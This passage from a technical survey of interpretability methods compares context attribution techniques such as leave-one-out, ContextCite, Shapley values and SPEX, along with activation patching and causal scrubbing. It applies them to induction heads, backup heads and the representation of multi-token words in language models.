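*TokenShapley* (2025) doesn't erase tokens. It compares the transformer's internal states as a nearest-neighbour model would, predicting from the most similar stored examples, because exact Shapley values are much faster to compute for such models. The resulting values describe the nearest-neighbour calculation, which may not match what the transformer depends on.

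Leave-one-out may still be the sensible choice when an experimenter can do only a few runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared it with Shapley values for removing unhelpful context and found it less accurate but reasonable when compute is limited.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) score the parts of a context by erasing them at random. They divide the context into parts, usually sentences, and keep each part with probability 1/2. They then run the language model on the remaining text and record the log odds of its original response. After 32 to 256 runs, they fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which parts were present. They fit it with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and use each part's weight as its score.

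This needs few runs because most responses depend on few sentences. One example used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant parts but only with the logarithm of the total number of parts. Across three kinds of task, scores from 32 runs matched or outperformed leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or text similarity.

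A linear model can't represent two tokens that work only together. Fitting one to every subset in the one-pair example gives each token a weight of 7.7 bits, the same as its Shapley value. But the fitted model predicts a gain of 11.6 bits when both tokens are present, instead of 15.5, and a gain of 3.9 bits when only one is present, instead of zero. It explains two-thirds of the variance. (In log odds, which ContextCite uses, the full gain would be 18.8 bits, but the proportions are the same.)

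With two pairs, each token gets a weight of 5.8 bits. These weights no longer equal the Shapley values, and they add up to more than the total gain. The fit also gets worse with more duplicates, explaining 57% of the variance with two copies of the pair and 13% with ten. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this failure when many parts of a context contain the same information. They recommend holding out a few random erasures to test whether the fitted model predicts them.

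Thirty-two runs may also be too few to estimate the weights of individual tokens. Suppose an experimenter estimates each weight in the one-pair example as a difference of averages. The standard error for a filler token would be 2.4 bits, and the largest of 126 filler weights would typically be about 6 bits, close to the 7.7 bits of the tokens that matter. With 256 runs, the standard error would fall to 0.8 bits. LASSO may do better than averages, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that linear models predicted the effects of random erasures less well for words than for sentences. They suggest that a response may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

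Measuring heads that match longer prefixes would take still more runs. If a prediction depends on five tokens together, random subsets keep all five in only one run out of 32.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared their fit with Kernel SHAP, which weights the subsets so that the fitted scores estimate Shapley values. With the same number of runs, ContextCite found parts whose removal did more damage, especially when there were few runs. This is a good reason to prefer ContextCite for finding influential text, but not for dividing a gain into shares. ContextCite also deletes text, but hiding the tokens would be safer for induction.

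*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor on many examples to use attention to predict the effects of erasures, so scoring a new prompt after training takes little compute. For induction, the predictor would need features beyond the query token's attention, because an induction head hardly attends to the match token.

### Measuring interactions

Some methods score combinations of tokens as well as single tokens. The simplest measure of interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$ compares the effect of erasing both with the effects of erasing each:

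$$I_{ij} = v(N) - v(N \setminus i) - v(N \setminus j) + v(N \setminus \{i, j\})$$

Here $N$ is the full set of tokens. A positive result means that the tokens add more together than the sum of what each adds alone, and a negative result means that they duplicate each other. In the one-pair example, the interaction between the match and source tokens is +15.5 bits. With two pairs, the interaction between a token from one pair and a token from the other is −15.5 bits. The interaction between the match and source tokens of the same pair is zero, because the other pair still supplies the information when either or both are removed.

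Averaging the same difference over random subsets of the other tokens shows both relationships. In the two-pair example, the average interaction is +11.6 bits within a pair and −3.9 bits between tokens of different pairs.

Measuring all interactions among up to $d$ tokens soon becomes impractical, because their number grows roughly as $n^d$. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few matter. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which tokens to mask, so that the pattern of changed outputs identifies the important combinations. In one test on a text of 128 sentences, it picked out the three sentences needed to answer a question, as a single three-way interaction.

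Their settings require about $3{,}840 \log n$ runs. For 128 tokens that is about 27,000 with a base-2 logarithm or 19,000 with a natural one.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model runs needed by assuming that when a set of tokens has a large interaction, smaller subsets of it also have large effects. The method masks random subsets of tokens, fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The paper tests it with $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ runs for $n$ tokens, or 1,792 to 7,168 runs for 128 tokens. On average, the fitted trees predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than linear models did. The linear models stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

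The idealised induction circuit satisfies their assumption. In the mathematical form that both methods use, the one-pair example has three effects of equal size: one for the match token, one for the source token and one for their combination. Neither paper tested induction, so it is still unknown whether real induction heads behave this way.

| Method | Runs for 128 tokens | Result with two identical pairs |
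|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 129 | Zero for every token |
| Erasing adjacent pairs | 128 | Zero for every pair |
| Erasing all earlier copies of a token together | At most 129 | 15.5 bits for A and for B |
| Erasing every set of one or two tokens | 8,257 | 15.5 bits when a set takes one token from each pair |
| Linear model fitted to random subsets | 32 to 256, probably more for tokens | 5.8 bits for each of the four tokens |
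| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 12,700 | 3.9 bits for each of the four tokens |
| ProxySPEX | 1,792 to 7,168 | Positive interactions within pairs, negative ones between them |
| SPEX | About 19,000 to 27,000 | The same as ProxySPEX |

For random strings, the most efficient approach is to combine leave-one-out with erasing all earlier copies of each token, which takes at most 257 runs. The experimenter already knows where the duplicates are, so there is little reason to run a search.

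### Comparing each share with 1/k

Leave-one-out scores can also be turned into shares, each compared with the equal share, $1/k$ for $k$ units of context. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller did this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026). They wanted to know whether attribution scores can distinguish between information that a model takes from its context and information already in its weights.

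They fine-tuned three models on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models questions with six passages of context, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. One of the attribution methods they tested, AttriBoT, approximates leave-one-out. They set its negative effects to zero and divided each remaining effect $\delta_i$ by the total:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\max(\delta_i, 0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \max(\delta_j, 0)}$$

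They labelled a passage "in-context" if its share was at least $1/k$ (16.7% with six passages) and "in-weight" otherwise. They used the same cut-off for TokenShapley's scores but a different rule for ContextCite's and TracLLM's. All four methods labelled about half of the passages correctly, with a best result of 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve.

This is weak evidence against leave-one-out. Trinh and colleagues tested the labels only on questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context. They labelled passages by where the text came from, so an "in-context" passage could be irrelevant to the model's answer. Even a perfect measure of each passage's effect might therefore have failed to recover the labels.

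The $1/k$ cut-off also doesn't measure how concentrated the information is. Exactly one of six passages passes if it has the whole effect, but also if it has 17.5% and the other five have 16.5% each, when the effect is spread almost evenly. Nor does the cut-off account for the absolute size of the effects, so at least one passage passes whenever any effect is positive, however small. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) has a similar problem when it labels retrieved documents as influential. Its threshold is usually the median score for the prompt, so about half of the documents pass by design.

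Duplicates make the $1/k$ rule fail completely. In the two-pair example, no leave-one-out effect is positive, so the rule would label every token "in-weight", even though the model can predict B only from its context. The study's own passages show signs of similar redundancy. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B recovered 56% of the accuracy gained from the full context when given only the passage that AttriBoT ranked highest. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 7% of the gain, so the other passages probably contained much of the same information.

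Trinh and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows its contents. The passage could also be redundant. With random strings, the model can't know the pair from training, so irrelevance and redundancy are the only remaining explanations.

Setting negative effects to zero distorts the shares by removing tokens that work against the prediction, which makes the profile look more concentrated. In the name-completion task that Dahiya and Blondin studied, for example, disrupting the first mention of the repeated name improved the prediction. This rule would treat that position as irrelevant.

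Setting negative effects to zero also turns random noise into positive scores, which makes the profile look more spread out. Suppose that the effects of 126 filler tokens in the one-pair example vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. These effects nearly cancel when added with their signs, but they add up to about 5 bits on average once the negative ones are set to zero, and filler then appears to have 14% of the total effect. Experimenters can limit both problems by reporting negative effects separately and by using control prompts to decide which effects are too small to count.

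## Finding which positions are read inside the model

Erasing a token from the prompt shows whether the prediction depends on that token, but not where the model holds the token's information afterwards. Luick's results by layer suggest that this location changes with depth. An experimenter can trace the information by replacing one position's state with its value from another prompt, or by blocking one position from attending to another, and then scoring the prediction again.

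### Replacing a state

State replacement, also known as activation patching, needs a second prompt, called the donor. The original is a planted-pair prompt, and the donor is the same prompt with its match token changed to a random token C.

1. Run the model on the donor and save the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Run the model on the original, but overwrite the stream at one position after one layer with the saved version. Later layers then compute from the altered stream.
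3. Record the rise in the surprisal of B, and repeat for the other positions and layers.

The table gives the rise in bits for the minimal circuit and the idealised model from the earlier calculations.

| Position replaced | Before the previous-token head | Between the two heads | After the induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Query | 0 | 0 | 15.5 |
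| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An erasure profile gives the match token a single score of 15.5 bits, while state replacement shows the same 15.5 bits at three positions in turn. In the reverse experiment, copying a state from the original run into the donor run restores the prediction in exactly the cells marked 15.5, so each of those states is both necessary and sufficient.

The experiment can detect only information that differs between the original prompt and the donor prompt, because replacing a state leaves any shared information unchanged. If the donor differs in its source token, the damage stays at the source position until the induction head runs.

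Researchers can also replace the output of one attention head at one position. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this and, as one control, replaces the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. Another control uses a donor that follows the same rule with different random tokens, so any effect that remains can't depend on the specific tokens. This second control would be informative for induction because, in the second mechanism Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, a head copies the match token's location. Its effect should therefore remain when the tokens change, as long as the pair stays in the same place.

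A replaced state can affect the prediction by many routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes path patching, which isolates one of them. The experimenter changes one head's output and freezes the outputs of all other heads, so the change can reach a chosen later head only by a direct path. The experimenter then does a final run using that later head's altered query, key or value. Path patching on the minimal circuit would show that the previous-token head affects the prediction through the induction head's keys.

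Some experiments use random noise instead of a donor, which can change what they measure. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", after which it predicts another number with a probability of about 88%. This probability fell to 82.5% when one attention head received a noisy version of the number, but stayed at 88.0% when the head received a different number. The noise probably removed the information that the token was a number, while the donor changed only which number it was.

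Replacing the stream at the source position can make it inconsistent with the prompt, even when the donor is natural. The stream there then marks B as following C, although the prompt still has A before B. This contradiction doesn't affect the minimal circuit, but it might affect a larger model.

### Blocking attention

Blocking attention changes the attention scores in the same way as the hiding method from the erasure experiments. However, it blocks only one route from a token, while the hiding method hides the token from every later position. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, narrows the block further by applying it only in chosen heads.

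This can distinguish mechanisms that have identical erasure profiles. The table compares the minimal circuit with the second mechanism in GPT-2, again as idealised rises in bits.

| Blocked route | Minimal circuit | Second mechanism in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source position attending to match position | 15.5 | 0 |
| Query position attending to match position | 0 | 15.5 |
| Query position attending to source position | 15.5 | 15.5 |

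Blocking removes everything that one position receives directly from another. State replacement changes only the information that differs between two prompts, but it affects every path out of the position.

The experimenter can also vary when a passage becomes visible. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, gave Mistral-7B long texts in which one passage associated a word with a seven-digit code and three other passages had the same form. A question at the end named the word and asked for the code.

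The model answered correctly in all 8 trials when the passage was visible from that word in the question onwards, but in only 2 of 8 when only the position predicting the first digit could attend to the passage. In a larger test, making the passage visible from one position before the word gave 75 correct answers out of 81, and making it visible from one position after gave none. Hiding the passage again before the model produced the digits also gave none. The passage therefore had to be visible both at the question's word and while the model copied the code, and testing only the final position would have missed the role of the question's word. This task is a looser kind of retrieval than "A B ... A", so the same may not hold for induction.

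Oskin also found that wrong content raises the loss more than missing content does. In one document, setting the value vectors of all distant tokens to zero raised the loss by 0.82 nats, while giving those tokens values that belonged to other words raised it by 2.8 to 3.1 nats. Replacing a source token also adds wrong content as well as removing the original.

### The causal scrubbing study

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation of a computation at once. The experimenter specifies which inputs each component uses, replaces all its other inputs with ones from an unrelated text, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

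The 2022 causal scrubbing study examined a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. Two heads in the second layer performed induction, and one in the first layer was a previous-token head. The study scored only predictions that came after certain tokens, chosen because induction usually predicts what follows them better than two-token statistics do. It kept cases where induction gave the wrong answer, which avoids some of the bias that filtering introduces.

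The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these predictions. Running the induction heads on a different text, while the rest of the model received the correct text, raised the loss to 0.213. The study scored each account of the induction heads by the share of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

In the simple account, called the minimal circuit, the induction heads take their queries and values directly from token embeddings, and their keys only from the previous-token head, which always attends one position back. Testing the queries, keys and values separately recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap, but testing them together recovered only 35%. The researchers then tried five refinements.

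| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the other first-layer heads, but let queries and values use only the current token and keys only the previous one | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
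| 4. For queries, treat those three heads as always attending to their own position; treat keys as in refinement 2 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Also let the previous-token head's attention vary between typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, multiplying the three separate shares gives almost exactly the combined share. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. One would expect this if induction needs the query, key and value to be right at the same time, and it explains how three partly successful tests can combine into a poor result.

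The first refinement helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. This changes the current token's representation predictably, and the induction heads have apparently adapted to the changed representation. With this refinement, the source token alone explained the values almost fully, but the queries and keys were still not fully explained.

The second refinement widened the position masks, which control how far back a query or key can draw on the real text. For each first-layer head, the study calculated what the head would move from each position in the real text and in the other text. It kept the real text's contributions for positions inside the mask and used the other text's contributions for the rest. The attention weights also came from the other text, so they contained no information about the real text.

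At the query position, a three-token mask admits the query token and the two tokens before it. At the source position, it admits the source token, the match token and the token before that. In "X A B ... X A", the heads can then use the match between the two X's. Three tokens at both the query and source positions was the smallest combination of nearby positions tested that captured nearly all of the effect.

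The match between one query and one source position therefore draws on six tokens, twice as many as in the minimal circuit. The prediction as a whole may use more, because the study applied the mask at every position, so each filler token still supplied its own key and value and could compete for attention. Testing whether the filler matters would require replacing it too.

The later refinements deal with attention in the first layer, where three heads often attend to all earlier copies of the current token. Since every copy has the same embedding, the result is nearly the same as attending to the current position. The third refinement ran these heads and the previous-token head normally, which recovered 91% of the gap but removed the restriction to nearby positions. The fourth treated the three heads as if they always attended to themselves, which restored that restriction and recovered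 86%.

The study reports a final figure of 89% in its introduction but 86% at the end of its main text. Both are correct. The 86% belongs to the fourth refinement, and the 89% belongs to the fifth, which appears only in an appendix. The fifth allows for cases where the previous-token head doesn't simply attend one position back, such as after a quotation mark or the word "a". (The appendix describes the improvement in the keys as a rise from 94% to 97%, but its own results show a rise from 91% to 94%.)

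### A stricter retest

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested similar accounts, apparently on the same model, with a stricter score. The causal scrubbing study compared average losses, so predictions that an account made too good could cancel out those it made too bad. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prevented this by taking the absolute change in loss for each token before averaging. They also scored every token in the text, including those where induction rarely helps.

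Their simple account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding the other first-layer heads' contributions from the same few positions raised this to 48.6%, and extending the matched context to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Three tokens was again the shortest window that worked well, although they counted slightly differently, using the three tokens before the source position for the key. Both the score and the data changed, so the lower percentages don't mean the earlier results were wrong.

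Much of the remaining effect was not induction but what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting, in which one of the two heads raises the probability of tokens simply because they have appeared before. The three-token account left 24% of the effect unexplained on predictions where induction helps, and 54% on predictions where copying any earlier token helps. Letting the parroting head's keys also depend on the token at the position it attends to raised the overall share explained to 73.5%.

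A high share shows that the chosen tokens are sufficient, but the model may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority predicts the outcome, so the remaining voters seem not to matter. Two copies of "A B" in a prompt could mislead an experimenter in the same way.

### Attention to longer matches in Mistral-7B

The two-layer model uses more than one matching token, but it is tiny, and larger models may work differently. Oskin measured where all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B attend while processing 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels.

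For each pair of a query position and an earlier position, Oskin counted how many tokens before the earlier position matched the most recent tokens at the query. One match makes the earlier position an ordinary induction target, and two or more mean a longer sequence has repeated. The comparison covered 192 million pairs. The table shows the attention the earlier position received as a multiple of the same head's average at that distance.

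| Heads | One matching token | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

In total, 107 heads gave at least three times their average attention to positions after a single matching token, and 101 of these gave clearly more to positions after longer matches. Most of the increase came from the second matching token. This fits the results from the two-layer model, where the tokens just before the match token also mattered.

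Most attention was unrelated to induction. About 60% went to sinks, such as the start-of-text token and the first newline, which heads attend to when they have no useful information to move. Oskin left sinks out of the remaining figures, in which 17.3% of attention went to function tokens, such as commas and articles, at least 65 positions back, and only 1.7% went to the token after the most recent earlier copy of the current token.

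Oskin concludes that the query reads nothing from the distant function tokens, because copying from the places where these tokens drew attention raised a simple forecaster's agreement with the model's top prediction by at most 0.14 percentage points. Every control that didn't use attention did better. This rules out a large role for the tokens in copying, but they could still affect the prediction in other ways, such as by indicating style or topic. Removing their contributions and rescoring would test this directly.

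Sixteen heads helped with forecasting because they attended to useful earlier copies of the current token. In about a tenth of the cases where the forecasting rule applied, the heads pointed to the right answer and a longest-match rule didn't. In nearly 80% of those cases, the copy they attended to shared no preceding tokens with the query. One example completed "to pay the" from "to tell the coach" in the previous scene. On natural text, looking only at matching tokens may therefore miss part of what determines where a head attends.

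Oskin didn't disable any of these heads, so the census doesn't show what they contribute to Mistral's predictions. A head's attention pattern doesn't always show how much influence it has. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention in a model for tables of data, but only one had a large effect when disabled. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, reports that translation models had dispensable heads with clear attention patterns and critical heads with patterns that were hard to interpret.

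### Induction heads as smoothed n-gram estimators

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens. Long contexts are more specific but rarely repeat, so practical n-gram models also use counts from shorter contexts, a technique called smoothing. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a two-layer transformer can do something very similar.

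In their construction, several first-layer heads each copy a token from a fixed distance back, so every position has a record of the $k$ tokens before it. A second-layer head compares this record with the last $k$ tokens of the prompt. Each match adds $\beta$ to the attention score. Let $n_s$ be the number of matches for position $s$, and $x_s$ the token there. The predicted probability of token $m$ is

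$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{s} e^{\beta n_s}}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\kappa$ is the attention score of the start-of-text token. (The original formula also allows a different $\beta$ for each distance.)

Longer matches get more weight because scores add up over matching tokens and the model exponentiates them to get attention weights. Each additional match therefore multiplies the weight by $e^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is very large, only the longest matches count. At smaller values, partial matches and even non-matching positions keep some attention.

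An idealised example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one earlier position has two matching tokens, four have one, and 95 have none. With $\beta = 5$ and no start-of-text token, the best match gets 97% of the attention. With $\beta = 2$, it gets 30%, the four partial matches share 16%, and the other 95 share 53%. An erasure profile would have one sharp peak in the first case and a long tail of small effects in the second, although both models use the same circuit.

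Spreading attention can improve predictions. If the exact context has occurred only once, what followed it may have been a coincidence, and similar contexts provide more evidence. The start-of-text token also helps by adding the same small amount to every token's count, which stops the model from treating unseen continuations as impossible.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which each token had five possible values and depended on the previous two tokens. When contexts with the same latest token tended to have similar continuations, the models spread attention over full and partial matches, and gave more weight to a match on the latest token than to a match on the one before it.

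In the census of Mistral-7B, attention rises with the number of matching tokens, as the theory predicts, but the rise slows after two. If each matching token multiplied attention by the same factor, the figures of 1.71 for one token and 3.80 for two would be followed by about 8.4 for three. The measured figure for three or more is 4.6. Older tokens may count for less, as they did in the small models. Attention may also be close to its maximum after two matches, since a head can't give any position a weight above one.

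### Context on both sides of the gap

A masked diffusion language model generates text by filling in masked tokens anywhere in the sequence. Unlike a left-to-right model, it can use the text after a masked token as well as the text before it. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small models of both kinds with the same architecture and compared how they perform induction.

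The researchers repeated a string of 256 random tokens, masked some tokens in one copy, and measured how much the intact copy raised the log-probability of the correct tokens. The diffusion models did about equally well whether the intact copy came first or second. Some first-layer heads attended to the token before the masked one, and others to the token after it. Heads in the next layer then found the token in the intact copy with matching neighbours and copied it.

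Catruna and Radoi measured how much nearby context these heads use by making only a short segment around the gap match the source. With no matching neighbours, the score was 0.03 nats. One matching neighbour on each side raised it to 2.28 nats, and two on each side raised it to 4.29 nats. Longer segments added almost nothing, so the window is five tokens wide, including the gap. This resembles the short windows in the two-layer left-to-right model, except that half of the context comes after the gap.

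The diffusion models' advantage came from having context on both sides of the gap. A two-layer diffusion model scored 4.39 nats with both sides visible, but only 2.23 with the nearby context after the gap hidden, below the left-to-right model's 3.46. In a separate test, the score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71 nats, as masking increased to 90%, provided that the two tokens on each side of the gap stayed visible. Hiding those tokens cut the score to about 0.5 nats.

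The loss from disabling a head is not that head's share of the induction score. In one model with a score of 3.59 nats, disabling the main previous-token head lowered the score by 2.10 nats, and disabling the main next-token head lowered it by 2.11. These losses add up to more than the score because both heads support the same copying step, just as leave-one-out can count a joint contribution twice. Catruna and Radoi tested only small models without feed-forward blocks, on random tokens, so windows in large diffusion models may be wider.

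### When other heads compensate

Disabling heads one at a time can also understate their importance, because other heads may do the same job. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the induction head with the highest prefix-matching score hardly affected pattern recognition, while disabling more than three effectively stopped it.

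Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this on repeated random strings, where the benefit comes almost entirely from induction. Disabling the five known induction heads in GPT-2 small removed 60.8% of the benefit. Disabling a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size in the same layers. Wang chose the 30 heads from the model's weights, based on how closely the outputs of some heads lined up with the inputs of others.

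Wang attributes the difference to redundant heads that have little effect individually. But the larger group could also include heads that supply the induction heads with information, and disabling those would stop induction even if no heads were redundant. Disabling the other 25 heads while leaving the five induction heads active would help distinguish between these explanations.

Backup heads are hard to find because they may do little until another head fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked in GPT-2 small for eight known backup heads, which help with the name-completion task when the main heads are missing. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one in the intact model scored 0.60 at identifying the backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their contribution grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

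Other heads can also compensate by suppressing the prediction less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text, one after another in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Backup heads contributed more with each step, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less and less and had almost stopped by the tenth step.

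Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such changes happen because some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, not because the model repairs itself. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition. Suppose that an induction head adds 4 to the logit of B and a later head subtracts a quarter of that. Disabling the induction head lowers the logit by only 3, although no other head has taken over its job. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test behaved this way. The other three didn't, and opposition alone doesn't explain why a backup head would start to copy the answer itself.

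Under either explanation, the loss from disabling a head is not the same as what the head contributes, so the protocol's comparison with induction heads disabled should remove them in growing groups until the loss levels off. Token erasure is less vulnerable to backup heads because a backup head can replace a missing induction head but can't copy a source token that has been erased from the prompt, unless the prompt contains another copy.

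## Words made of several tokens

An erasure profile scores single tokens, but a token is often just part of a word. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", and "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Capital letters can change the split, so "Hawaii" has two tokens and "hawaii" has four. If "the windowpane" occurs early in a prompt and "the" occurs again later, a model could copy "window", then "p", then "ane". It could also copy the whole word at once, and its prediction of "window" might then depend on all three tokens.

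### Two routes for copying

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found attention heads of both kinds by replacing the output of one head at a time. The intact prompt contained some random tokens, a name such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), a newline, the same random tokens again, and a final "w". The corrupted prompt had different random tokens in place of everything before the newline, so there was nothing to copy. The experimenters took a head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the intact prompt and put it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.

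The concept copying score of head $h$ is the average rise in the probability of the name's second token, $c_2$, which the model predicts one position later:

$$\mathrm{concept}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt, output of } h \text{ replaced}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})\big]$$

Here $C$ is a set of 1,024 names. A head that copies only "w" has no obvious way to make "ax" more likely, so a high score suggests that the head moved information about the whole word. The token copying score uses random tokens instead of a name and measures how much the probability of the first token rises at the position where the replacement happens.

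As a check, the experimenters measured how much each head raised the probability of the second random token. The largest effects were at least three times smaller than for names in all four models. However, the scores are tiny. The top concept-copying head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, and the next head's score was about a tenth of that. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show how much of the copying each head does.

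The two kinds of head attend to different tokens. With "the" as the query token, the top token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B attended to "window", the source token, while the top concept-copying heads attended to "ane", the end of the word. Across all heads, the token copying score correlated with attention to the source token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlated with attention to the word's last token (0.44). A few heads attended to both.

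The experimenters then disabled each group by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over other text. They gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a second list to complete, made up of translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. In another version, both lists contained random tokens. These are the results for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Concept-copying heads disabled | Token-copying heads disabled |
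|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copy or capitalise English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Large drop | Little change |

English words probably survived both tests because either route can copy them. Disabling both groups of heads together would test this explanation. When the experimenters disabled 32 token-copying heads and prompted the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, writing "comments on his lines" where the original had "comments to his lines".

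The routes are less separate in some other models. Llama-3-8B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but in OLMo-2-7B, disabling concept-copying heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token-copying heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. The paper has no firm explanation, but points out that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion. Even in Llama-2-7B, the separation was weaker for words of only one token. The list tasks scored only the first token of each answer, so the evidence that a head carries a whole word comes mainly from the concept copying score.

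### The erasure effect

A head can copy "windowpane" from the position of "ane" only if the state there represents the whole word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied what such states contain. They trained linear probes to take the state at one position and identify the token there, each of the three tokens before it, or the next one. They trained separate probes for each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

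They tested the probes on names from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only the statements that each model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7B and 5,495 for Llama-3-8B. They also tested the probes on multi-token words and named entities from 500 Wikipedia articles.

At the last token of a multi-token name, the probes' accuracy for that token and the ones before it dropped sharply in the early layers. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens. At single-token names, the probes could still identify the previous token nearly every time, so the drop wasn't a feature of names in general. Multi-token words and entities from Wikipedia showed the same drop in both models. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word.

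In the paper's title, "token erasure" refers to this loss of information from the model's hidden state, not to erasing tokens from the prompt. A probe may fail to recover "window" from the state at "ane" even though erasing "window" from the prompt would ruin the prediction.

The probes had little training data, averaging about 13 examples for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary and about 3 for each of the 128,000 in Llama-3-8B's. This probably lowered their accuracy everywhere, but it doesn't explain why the drop was so much larger at the ends of words.

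Feucht and colleagues used the effect to score how word-like a sequence of tokens is. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the fall between layers 1 and 9, counting from zero, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\ \sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

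where $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if position $t+i$ is inside the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before the start. For "D", "urs", "ley", the formula has seven terms. Four add the losses inside the word: "ley", "urs" and "D" at the position of "ley", and "D" at the position of "urs". The other three subtract the losses of tokens before the word.

If the probabilities for those earlier tokens didn't change, a three-token sequence could score at most 4/7, or 0.57, and a two-token sequence at most 0.4. But the top results for Llama-2-7B include "lower case", listed as three tokens with a score of 0.74, and "storm", as two tokens with a score of 0.72. Scores this high are possible under the formula only if the tokens before the sequence became easier to recover between layers 1 and 9, so a high score doesn't measure the erasure effect alone.

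Their algorithm divides a text into units by scoring every sequence and keeping the highest-scoring ones that don't overlap. For Llama-2-7B, it found about 1,800 multi-token sequences that occurred more than once in the Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were words or named entities. For Llama-3-8B, it found about 900, and only 5% were words or named entities. Some of the rest may be real units, such as "gold medalists", but the top sequence in one short biography was ". After the Games she commented". The algorithm also missed over 98% of the multi-token words in the text. For experiments that need word boundaries, the spaces in the text are a better source.

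### What a failed probe shows

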